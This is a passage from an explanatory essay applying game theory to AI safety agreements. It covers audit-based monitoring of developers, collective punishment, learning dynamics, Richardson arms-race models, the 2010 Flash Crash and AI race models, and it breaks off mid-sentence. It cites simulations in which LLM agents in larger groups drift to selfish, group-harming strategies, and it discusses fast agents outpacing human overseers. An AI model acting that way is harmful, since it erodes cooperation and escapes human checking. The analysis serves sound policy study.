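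For example, suppose restraint is worth 1 a month to each developer and a breach gains 1 extra. The others can permanently push an offender's payoff down to 0 without hurting one another. Inspectors audit one of the *N* developers each month, so they catch a breach that month with probability 1/*N*. At a discount rate of 1% a month, future restraint is worth 99 to each developer, so a breach has an expected loss of 99/*N*. That is enough to deter it if there are at most 99 developers. At 8% a month, the limit is 11. If audits also clear one in ten of the breaches they examine and wrongly flag one in ten compliant developers, the limits fall to 69 and 8.

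Real audits take longer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. With one audit every eleven weeks, the same error rate and the higher discount rate, inspectors could deter breaches only if there were at most two developers. Audits that also uncovered earlier breaches would do better. Inspectors must also choose developers unpredictably. Under a fixed rota, a developer that had just passed an audit could safely break the limit until its next audit approached.

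### What industry totals can't do

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion using differential privacy, a concept from data protection. Differential privacy limits how much a published statistic can reveal about any one person, such as a survey respondent. In a repeated game, the same limit protects cheats because it makes it harder for other players to tell what any one player did.

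They argue that only the fear of worse treatment later stops an actor from taking an immediate gain. How others treat it depends on the signals they see. If an actor's conduct barely changes the probability of any signal, a breach barely changes how others treat it later, so it may as well take the gain. Suppose no actor can change the probability of any set of signals by more than a factor of *e*^ε plus a further γ. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and small ε and γ, no equilibrium can deter a breach that gains more than *d*/(1 − *d*) × (ε + γ).

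A random audit of one actor in a thousand has ε = 0 and γ = 0.001. At a discount rate of 1% a month, it can deter a breach worth at most about a tenth of the payoff range.

The same bound applies to market prices and to noisy counts of how many actors did what. If the noise stays the same size while the group grows, each actor's effect on the statistic shrinks towards zero. Combining several such statistics improves detection only slowly. Inspectors who looked at both total chip sales and total electricity use would still learn very little about whether one of a thousand AI companies had broken a limit.

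This result also makes large groups more predictable. In some games, the folk theorem allows equilibria that are worse for everyone than any equilibrium of the one-off game. Pai and colleagues point out that noise in a large group rules these out along with the cooperative ones, leaving only outcomes close to an equilibrium of the one-off game. The developers' game has no equilibria this bad, because a developer that always breaks the limit gets at least the payoff from mutual breach. A crowded AI industry with poor monitoring might therefore be stable in the sense that nobody wants to change course, while everyone ignores the safety limit.

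### Why punishing everyone works badly

Many agreements rest on a collective threat to end the deal if anyone cheats. This threat can work between two actors, but it gets much weaker as the group grows.

Under one possible rule, all the developers stop cooperating after a single bad result in the monthly audit. Because the audit has a 10% error rate, this happens in one month out of ten even if they are all innocent, however many of them there are. A breach by one developer raises the chance by only 0.8/*N*, because the inspectors usually look at someone else. The earlier formula for the value of restraint then has *L* = 1 + 8/*N*, which gives 1 − *N*/8. Two developers keep three quarters of the benefit, four keep half, and eight get nothing. More patience doesn't help as long as they react to each audit separately. When the penalty falls only on the developer that failed the audit, restraint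 is worth about 0.88 for any number of developers up to the limits of 69 and 8.

Better information doesn't solve the problem. Suppose everyone sees a separate verdict on every developer each month, with the same error rate. If the developers all stop cooperating as soon as a few look guilty, false verdicts will soon end the agreement even if nobody cheats. If they wait until many look guilty, a single breach will almost never determine whether cooperation ends, so only an enormous punishment can deter it. The punishment is the loss of future cooperation, so it can be that large only if the developers care a great deal about the future. The table shows the highest monthly discount rate at which restraint can be an equilibrium, using the best threshold for each group.

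| Number of developers | Everyone is punished | Only those who look guilty are punished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 6% | 41% |
| 20 | 2% | 41% |
| 50 | 0.14% | 41% |
| 100 | 0.004% | 41% |

A collective threat could keep a hundred developers restrained only if a payoff more than two thousand years away were still worth over a third of what it would be worth today.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this pattern is general. With independent noise, collective incentives fail unless patience, measured by 1/(1 − *d*), grows exponentially with the number of actors. The theorem doesn't involve channel capacity, because even perfect information about the outcomes of everyone's conduct doesn't help if the response must fall on everyone. The same weakness of shared punishment explains Sannikov and Skrzypacz's result about two firms that react too quickly.

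The practical advice is to aim penalties at individuals even when information is scarce. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe this as a new prediction that experiments could test. There is little evidence on it so far, although the maple syrup federation is consistent with it.

### Actors who never cooperate

So far, we have assumed that every actor would keep to the limit if doing so were in its interest. A large group probably contains a few that won't, whatever the incentives. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) show in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* that these few can end restraint among the rest, even if all the actors are extremely patient and see everything the others do.

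The result mainly requires that actors are anonymous, so nobody can single out an offender, and that in any round an actor does better by breaking the limit than by keeping it. It also requires some uncertainty about the number of bad apples. Suppose a rational actor copies the bad apples. The group sees one more non-cooperator, but the higher number was almost as likely anyway. Its members therefore respond much as they would to one more genuine bad apple, and the imitator does about as well as a bad apple. If restraint were common, bad apples would do better than restrained actors, so the restrained actors would all want to imitate them.

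A few bad actors are enough to make it hard to detect someone imitating them. If a large group contains ten on average, one imitator changes the probability that the number of apparent bad actors falls in any given range by at most about 13 percentage points. The argument fails if everyone knows the exact number of bad actors, because an imitator would then make the count too high.

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games*, drop the assumption of anonymity and find that identifying offenders helps sustain cooperation only if the group can hold an offender's payoff below the average. In their example, players choose whether to work for the common good and can send each other money. Voluntary rewards fail there because a player who never works and never pays anyone still benefits from other people's work, and so always ends up above the average. Fines that an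 offender can't refuse do work, as does a single wealthy outsider who reliably pays everyone who contributes.

A second example shows why restraint on AI may be especially vulnerable. Players meet in pairs, and each can give up 1 to give its partner 3. If helping benefits nobody else, players can punish an offender by refusing to help it while they help each other. But if each act of help also gives every bystander more than 1, the offender gains so much from the others' cooperation that refusing to help it is too weak a punishment. Safety work can have large benefits for bystanders too. If restraint prevents a disaster, a developer that broke the limit is just as safe as everyone else. To deter that developer, the others would need to take away something their restraint doesn't provide, such as its chips or customers.

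Groups can also avoid the problem by splitting up. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?*, note that smaller groups can sustain cooperation but lose some trade with outsiders. In their model, players meet in random pairs, and cooperation fails when the discount rate times the square root of *N* is large, even if players can identify one another. On the same rough scaling as before, cooperation fails when *N* is far above 10,000 at a discount rate of 1% a month, or far above about 150 at 8%.

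### A few developers and many agents

Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and for them the number of actors matters less than the quality of the evidence and how soon they expect the contest to end. If each company were judged monthly, with a 10% error rate, even a collective threat could keep six developers restrained at a discount rate of 8% a month. Real evidence is much scarcer, and adding a seventh company would affect restraint less than adding a second team of inspectors.

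Extra developers matter more if one can take the whole market by breaking the limit. Suppose *N* developers share a market equally, and one that breaks the limit captures all of it for a month before the others end cooperation for good. Even with perfect monitoring, restraint then survives only if *N* is at most 1/(1 − *d*), which is 100 at a discount rate of 1% a month and 12 at 8%. This is why the near-converse requires the gain from a breach to stay bounded. If the market also grows with the number of developers, the gain grows too, and even perfect monitoring cannot offset it.

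Differences in size can make monitoring easier. The impossibility theorem limits the average temptation, so a few actors can face large temptations and still hold back. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of a seller who chooses between high and low quality while many buyers decide whether to buy. Only the seller is tempted to cheat, so one bit of information about the seller each round can keep quality high, no matter how many buyers there are. If a few AI developers could do most of the damage, inspectors could concentrate on them and largely ignore the thousands of small companies that use their models.

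The assumption of independent noise fits AI less well. A new chip or a published technique can improve every developer's models at once, and rivals might mistake the improvement for many breaches at once. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if noise is independent only between groups of *K* actors, *KC* replaces *C* in the theorem. If all actors share the same noise, the limit no longer tightens as the group grows. Shared noise can even help, because a model that improves much more than the rest will stand out when rivals compare developers.

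There could be thousands of automated agents or more, so monitoring has to grow with their number. It does when each agent has its own record, like eBay's ratings of individual sellers, or when agents meet in pairs and each sees what its partner did. Monitoring capacity per agent then stays about the same, and extra agents need not make restraint harder. But if an agent can return under a new name after a penalty, others can't target it with penalties, and it can free-ride anonymously.

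Early evidence from language models is consistent with this. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes simulations with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where selfish behaviour hurts the group. When successful strategies could spread, larger groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games, while groups of four kept some cooperation in two. The simulations tested which strategies spread, not whether threats of punishment work, so they support the theorems only loosely.

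## Do fast automated reactions settle down or feed on one another?

Even when restraint is an equilibrium, actors may never reach it, or may not return to it after a shock. In the earlier missile example, 20 missiles each was an equilibrium whether the two states reacted weakly or strongly to each other, but they returned to it only if they reacted weakly. This matters more for automated agents, which can react to one another thousands of times before a person checks on them.

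### Learning without knowing what rivals want

Suppose several actors keep adjusting their strategies, and each sees what the others do but knows only its own payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call this kind of adjustment "uncoupled". They prove that no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to lead to a Nash equilibrium, the kind discussed so far, even in games that have only one. The theorem covers any smooth uncoupled rule that changes strategies based on everyone's current strategies, however clever or selfish the actors are.

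One of their examples has three players. Suppose companies A, B and C each choose one of two data routes every day. A wants to avoid B, B wants to avoid C, and C wants to avoid A. If both routes are equally good, the only equilibrium is for each company to choose at random with equal odds. Now suppose C gains 10% more from avoiding A on the first route than on the second. In the new equilibrium, A uses the first route about 52% of the time, because otherwise C would favour one route. A's equilibrium odds therefore depend on C's payoffs, which A doesn't know.

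If C has the 10% preference, the equilibrium has A at 52% and B and C at 50%, so a reliable rule must leave A at 52% there. If C has no preference, A should return to 50% from the same positions. But A has the same information in both cases, so the rule still leaves it at 52%. A's rule therefore doesn't directly correct A's own deviation from equilibrium, and the same is true of B and C. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink then add up to zero, so the disturbances can't all shrink.

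Seeing each other's actions therefore does not guarantee that actors find an equilibrium. If they also knew each other's payoffs, they could calculate the equilibrium and move straight to it. Hart and Mas-Colell point out that others' actions are much easier to observe than their motives. This is probably true of AI developers too, since a rival can count a company's data centres more easily than it can tell how much the company values being first.

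The theorem has exceptions. Uncoupled rules can reliably find the equilibrium in some families of games, including those that players can solve by ruling out actions that are never worth taking. The developers' one-off game can be solved this way, so developers who simply move towards higher payoffs will quickly learn to break the safety limit.

Randomness also helps. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, a later paper by Hart and Mas-Colell, shows that actors who sometimes move at random and remember the last two periods can find an equilibrium, if the game has one in which nobody needs to randomise. But they find it by searching, which could take a very long time, since ten actors with ten options each have ten billion combinations to search.

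### What simple rules can learn

Actors can much more easily learn a looser kind of equilibrium, called a correlated equilibrium. It can be described with an imaginary mediator who draws a combination of actions at random, using odds that everyone knows, and privately tells each actor its part. The odds are a correlated equilibrium if no actor gains by disobeying while the others obey. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red expects the cross traffic to go and so prefers to wait, while a driver who sees green expects the others to wait and so prefers to go.

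Actors don't need a real mediator to learn this. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, propose a rule called regret-matching. After each round, an actor compares the action it just took with each alternative. It works out how much more it would have earned on average if it had chosen the alternative every time it took that action. It then switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, and otherwise repeats the action. If everyone follows the rule, the frequencies of the combinations of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria in the long run. Each actor needs to know only its own payoffs and the history of play.

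This guarantee applies to the average over a long history, so the actors may keep changing what they do. That may be good enough for agents that route internet traffic, but it is less reassuring if one bad week could start a conflict.

A correlated equilibrium can also be bad for everyone. In the developers' game, a developer that kept the limit would have gained 2 more units by breaking it in each round when its rival kept it, and 1 more unit in each round when its rival broke it. A developer that broke the limit would have done worse by keeping it. Regret-matching therefore leads both to break the limit, which is the only correlated equilibrium of the one-off game. Regret-matching doesn't support restraint because regret is calculated as if the rival's past actions would have stayed the same, which leaves out the punishment that a breach would have provoked.

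### More players, less settling down

In *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016) studied what happens to learning as the number of players grows. They drew each game's payoffs at random and then held them fixed. Their players used a version of experience-weighted attraction, a learning rule that matches fairly well how people learn simple games.

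Under this rule, each player keeps a score for every action. In each round, the player reduces the old score by a fraction α, which measures how fast it forgets, and adds the payoff the action would have earned against the others' current strategies. The probability of choosing an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power β times its score. The player ignores the scores when β is zero and almost always takes the highest-scoring action when β is very large.

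When players forget quickly or respond weakly to the scores, they settle into a single equilibrium. Otherwise, they settle into one of several equilibria if their interests are broadly aligned, but learning is usually chaotic if one player's gain tends to be another's loss. In chaotic learning, play never settles, and tiny differences at the start lead to completely different paths. In one three-player simulation, the probability of a single action varied over time by a factor of up to 10²⁰.

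Adding players makes settling down harder. When the players' payoffs are unrelated and each has very many actions, learning settles into a single equilibrium only if

α/β > √( *e* × (*p* − 1) ),

where *p* is the number of players. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 3.3 for five, 4.9 for ten and 11.5 for fifty. A larger group therefore has to forget faster or react more weakly. This is awkward for restraint, because players need to remember breaches in order to punish them.

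In the chaotic games, payoffs also alternated between calm and turbulent periods, as prices do in financial markets. A few quiet months would therefore be weak evidence that a group of learning agents had settled down.

These results describe complicated games in general and may not apply to a particular one. The formula assumes random payoffs and very many actions. Sanders and colleagues could simulate only two to five players, because a game with ten players and ten actions each requires a hundred billion payoffs. Their simulations broadly agreed with the theory, but less closely for five players, who had only four actions each. Real games also have more structure than random ones. For example, players using this rule in the one-off developers' game would settle on breaking the limit, however many of them there were.

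### When each reaction provokes the next

Chaotic learning is hard to predict, but actors can also destabilise one another predictably. Lewis Richardson, who developed the classic mathematical model of an arms race, thought that people were guided by "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical" (quoted in Faria and Martynyuk, 2026, *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*). In his equations, each country builds more arms when its rival has more, and fewer when its own arms become a burden. An automated agent with a fixed rule could behave this mechanically, even if people don't.

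Richardson's model extends easily from two actors to *N* equal ones. If *x* is one actor's level of arms, then

yearly change in *x* = *k* × (sum of the others' arms) − *a* × *x* + *g*.

Here *k* is how strongly the actor reacts to the others' arms, *a* is how strongly the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* is hostility that doesn't depend on anyone's arms. If every actor has the same amount, *x*, the others' arms total (*N* − 1) × *x*. Each actor's arms then change by *g* − (*a* − *k*(*N* − 1)) × *x* a year, so the system settles only if *a* is greater than *k*(*N* − 1). The table uses *a* = 1, *k* = 0.2 and *g* = 1.

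| Number of actors | Level at which each settles | Time for half of a shared increase to fade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.9 years |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.2 years |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 years |
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 years |
| 6 | none (grows by 1 a year) | never |
| 7 | none (eventually doubles every 3.5 years) | never |

With five actors, each has four times as many arms as it would with two, even though none of them is more hostile. The system also takes about four times as long to recover from a shock. If recoveries keep getting slower, the system may be close to runaway escalation.

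The number of actors matters here because each one reacts to the sum of all the others' arms, as a state might if it feared an alliance of its rivals. A company might instead watch only its strongest competitor, and then the condition for stability is that *a* is greater than *k*, however many companies there are. Actors can also stabilise the race by leaving the arms of friends and neutrals out of the sum.

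### Acting fast on old news

Richardson's original equations assume that everyone has up-to-date information. To see what a delay does, suppose a program rents servers for a company and tries to keep their number on target. Its usage reports are two minutes old, and the company suddenly has eight servers too many. Every minute, the program cancels as many servers as the latest report shows to be surplus. From then on, the surplus in successive minutes is

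8, 8, 8, 0, −8, −16, −16, −8, 8, 24, 32.

By the third minute the surplus is gone, but the reports still show eight extra servers, so the program cancels eight more in each of the next two minutes. It then responds to the shortage by renting too many, and the swings keep growing. If it corrected only a quarter of the reported surplus each minute, it would overshoot by about one server and then settle.

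When an actor continuously corrects an error at rate *b*, using information that is *t* old, the error dies away only if *b* × *t* is below π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly that value, the error swings back and forth without growing or shrinking. The error changes fastest as it passes zero, a quarter of a cycle after its peak. The correction is also largest then, because the actor's information still shows the peak. A quarter of a cycle is π/2 radians, which is where the 1.57 comes from. With a longer delay, the actor keeps correcting in the same direction after the error has changed sign, which makes the next swing larger.

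An actor whose information is a month old can therefore safely correct at a rate of up to 1.57 per month. If the information is six months old, the limit falls to about 0.26 per month. An actor near this limit that doubles its speed must also halve the age of its information to stay within it. The students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment could react within a second without trouble because they saw each other's choices almost instantly.

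Faria and Martynyuk calculate the exact limit on the delay for two countries in Richardson's model when both their reactions to each other and their self-restraint depend on old information. The limit is a third as long as an earlier researcher calculated. For two equal countries, the condition is (*a* + *k*) × *t* < 1.57, where *t* is the delay. With *a* = 1 and *k* = 0.2 a year, the delay must be less than about 1.3 years.

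Past that point, the two countries overtake each other by growing amounts. The one ahead on the old figures cuts back while the other builds up, and both continue after they have drawn level. The same limit on delay applies to any number of equal actors, as long as *a* is greater than *k*(*N* − 1). In this model, extra actors can cause runaway growth, and too much delay causes widening swings. The swings in a real race would eventually stop growing, and Faria and Martynyuk show that a more realistic model can produce a steady cycle instead.

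The effect of a delay depends on which information is old. If each actor can adjust to its own level immediately and only news of the others arrives late, the system settles for any delay as long as *a* is greater than *k*(*N* − 1), so late news about rivals is fairly harmless by itself. But states often take years to change their own forces, because they have to pass budgets and build factories. An AI developer that steers by its lead over a rival has a similar problem, because it can only measure that lead as of its last news of the rival.

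### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints their summary.

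Traders were already nervous that day because of the European debt crisis. Much of the trouble began in E-Mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy these contracts had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which officials identified to the *New York Times* as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 of them, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale.

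High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and accumulated about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 to reduce their holdings, and while doing so they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of the total volume. The fund's program responded to the extra volume by selling faster, and the price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

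Then the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price fell another 1.7% in about 15 seconds.

The fund's program used volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, but its own sales added to the volume, and so did traders who resold what they had just bought. Because the program sold 9% of the volume, this feedback alone would have made its sales grow without limit only if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute. With less trading than that, the feedback would still have amplified its sales.

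At 2:45:28, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to recover.

By then, the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programs that paused after large price moves so that people could check what was happening. Some firms suspected bad data, and others feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about yet. Many offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew. Some sell orders then met only "stub quotes", placeholder offers at absurd prices that nobody expects to use. Shares changed hands for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at least 60% away from the 2:40 price, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

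### What caused it

The regulators' account gives the fund's program a large role. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, responded that the fund made less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall and sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. The exchange had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' own figures support the second claim. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause and the other 40,000 in roughly the next six, so it sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The fund couldn't have caused the crash by itself, though it could still have done a lot of damage when there were few buyers.

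Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of individual trades on May 6 and the three days before, and found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is evidence against their programs having malfunctioned or reacted abnormally to the fall. But trading that is harmless when there are many buyers can still push prices down further once those buyers have left.

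*The Flash Crash* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) offers suggestive evidence that a breakdown in trading between markets was a further cause. Some traders normally keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another. If they stop, a seller in one market can reach only the buyers there. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the research, prices in different markets had diverged just before the crash, and the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. The US government later accused another trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, but his role is also disputed.

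These explanations are compatible. Each describes a different part of the loop, and the evidence doesn't show how far prices would have fallen if one part had been missing.

### Why the pause seems to have worked

The exchange's pause came after the E-Mini had dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts, according to Duffy's (2010) testimony to the US Senate for CME. No person could have judged in that time whether the price made sense.

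During the pause, nobody could trade, but information kept arriving and traders could enter or cancel orders. In terms of the delay rule, the exchange cut the speed of action to zero while traders' information caught up. CME credits the pause with the recovery, and the timing fits, but this was a single event and prices might have turned around then anyway.

Pauses seem to have done harm in the share market, where each firm's program stopped separately. Each stop protected the firm but removed a buyer while other people's sell orders kept coming. By contrast, the exchange had stopped buyers and sellers of the E-Mini together.

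Later rules relied more on halting trading for everyone. From June 2010, a share in the S&P 500 stopped trading for five minutes on all US exchanges if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes later that year. In 2013, price bands replaced the five-minute rule. Exchanges now block trades too far from a share's recent average price, and pause trading in the share if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Regulators also lowered the threshold for halting the whole share market from a 10% fall to a 7% fall, because the fall on May 6 hadn't reached 10%.

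Flash crashes have continued. INSEAD Knowledge mentions several in 2019 and one in 2013, which came after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. Traders acted on the new report before anyone had checked it.

### How much of this applies to AI agents?

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect more instability as fast agents spread, because competition rewards agents that act faster than their human overseers can. They also worry that many agents may run on the same few models. Such agents could respond to the same signal in the same way and all buy or sell at once. Many agents could then be making only a few independent decisions.

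Simple learning programs already show some of these problems. Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards, reliably finds the best strategy under modest conditions when one agent learns alone. When several agents with partly conflicting interests use it together, their strategies can go round in cycles. Hammond and colleagues also describe research on automated bidders in second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. The main advantage of this design is that it is meant to make bidding what the item is worth to you the best strategy. That advantage is lost when bidding programs adapt to one another and fail to settle on such bids, as can happen.

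There is little evidence from more advanced models. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos among the most advanced AI systems, and noted that most research had used simple agents in small, abstract games. One of the few examples with large models connected GPT-4(V), which can interpret images, and DALL-E 3, which draws them, in a loop. The output stayed stable from some starting points but not others, so testing only a few could easily miss the unstable ones.

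Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require pauses in safety-critical systems, or make agents return to an earlier strategy when their behaviour passes a threshold. For the most important systems, they also suggest limiting the number of interacting agents and the size and frequency of their learning updates. The models above give some support to each of these ideas. In Richardson's model, fewer actors make runaway growth less likely, and smaller corrections are safer when information is old. Staggering the updates could also keep agents from all changing course at once, but each would then have to adapt to others that were still changing.

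## Does seeing a rival's progress calm a race or drive it?

In Richardson's arms race model, countries respond mechanically to the weapons they see. AI developers can also choose what to give up, including safety, to keep pace. In race models of this choice, several actors compete to finish a powerful technology first, each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions, and an accident harms everyone. In some of these models, the actors would be safer if they knew less about each other.

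### Three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first advanced AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

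A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *h*, where *h* is its enmity towards its rivals. It doesn't care who wins if *h* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *h* is 1. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, so a high μ means that skill matters much more than dropping precautions.

With an *h* of 1 and a μ of 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

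| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the first row, all the teams are in the same position and choose the same safety level. A team that cuts safety slightly is slightly more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous. The extra danger matters only if the team would have won anyway, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five. Each team therefore risks less by cutting safety when there are more teams. The equilibrium safety level is μ/(*hN*), where *N* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. This gives complete safety with two teams and a level of 0.4 with five.

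In the second row, weaker teams take more risks. With two teams, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Disasters therefore happen mostly when even the best team is weak.

In the third row, only the best team's lead over the second-best matters. With an *h* of 1, the second team gets nothing from losing, so it would give up almost all its precautions if that let it win. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3, and if the two teams are tied, it takes no precautions.

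Both trends have exceptions. When enmity and μ are low, secrecy can be riskier than openness. With two teams and both values at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With an *h* of 1 and a μ of 10, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak.

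The model depends on strong assumptions. The highest score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team chooses only once, so nobody can punish a team for skimping on precautions, and there are no agreements between teams. The first row is also hard to apply today. Armstrong and colleagues argued that teams are effectively ignorant of their own capabilities because they know their resources but not how hard AI is to build. That was more plausible in 2013 than it is for companies that now measure how much AI is speeding up their research.

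### When luck matters too

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their two-state version,

chance of winning = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results match those of Armstrong and colleagues.

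Disclosure has two opposing effects in this model. If rivals learn that they are far apart, both can take more safety precautions, but if they learn that they are close, both cut corners.

Suppose the race is perfectly decisive, enmity is 0.9 and the leader's capability is 1.2. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety level of 1.2/1.9, or 0.63, whatever its rival's capability turns out to be. If capabilities are public, it chooses its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1:

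| Rival's capability | Leader's safety if capabilities are secret | Leader's safety if capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Disclosure raises the risk of disaster from 37% to 89% against the close rival and lowers it to 11% against the distant one. Disclosure leaves the risk unchanged when the rival's capability is about 0.63. If the rival is equally likely to have any capability below the leader's, disclosure barely changes the leader's average safety.

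The effect of disclosure depends on how decisive capability is, a parameter called *m*. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure lowers the overall risk when *m* is below 6 and raises it when *m* is higher. Two states that know they are level cut corners because each thinks a small advantage will decide the race. That motive weakens quickly as luck plays a larger part. Under secrecy, the danger comes mainly from weak states that assume they are behind, and a little luck changes their calculations much less.

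The size of disclosure's effect also depends on how much capabilities can differ. In a perfectly decisive race where capabilities range up to 1.44, the risk is about 49% whether or not states disclose. If capabilities range up to 3, the risk is 13% under secrecy and 27% with disclosure.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States quickly built more missiles, then learned in 1961 that it had about 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States correctly learned that its rival was slightly ahead, and it hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. These cases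 show how the two effects could work, but they aren't independent tests, because they involved the same rivals in the same years and closely related rockets.

Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that effort would produce a bomb. If AI follows the same path, disclosure will be most useful early and most dangerous near the end, when actors may most want to know where their rivals stand.

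Close races are not always the most dangerous, though. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A laggard that is a bitter enemy of the leader and still capable may gamble on an unsafe version because it has no other way to win. In that case, catching up lowers the risk. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, it doesn't gamble, and catching up raises the risk. Telling rivals exactly how far apart they are could therefore calm some pairs and provoke others. None of these models includes the possibility that a laggard might try to sabotage the leader.

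### Is it worth racing at all?

In two newer models, states can only accelerate or hold back. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries, one of which will certainly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The first to develop it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both lose *c* because of the extra danger. A country that holds back has an even chance of finishing first if the other also holds back, but only a chance of *x* if the other accelerates.

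A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. For example, if *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is a quarter, the gain is 2. Both countries then accelerate if *c* is 1, but mutual restraint is an equilibrium if *c* is 3.

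Some developers talk as if they were in the second situation. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." This is weak evidence about what his company would do, because the answer didn't commit him to anything.

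Even in the coordination game, mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium. Once one country accelerates, both incur *c* anyway, so the other gains nothing by holding back, however large *c* is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when the winner gains a large advantage, players race as if there were no risk of catastrophe.

As in the developers' game, repetition can rescue restraint. In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn something from ordinary AI. Each earns *C* if both hold back and *D* if both accelerate, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If the countries must fix their strategies in advance, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

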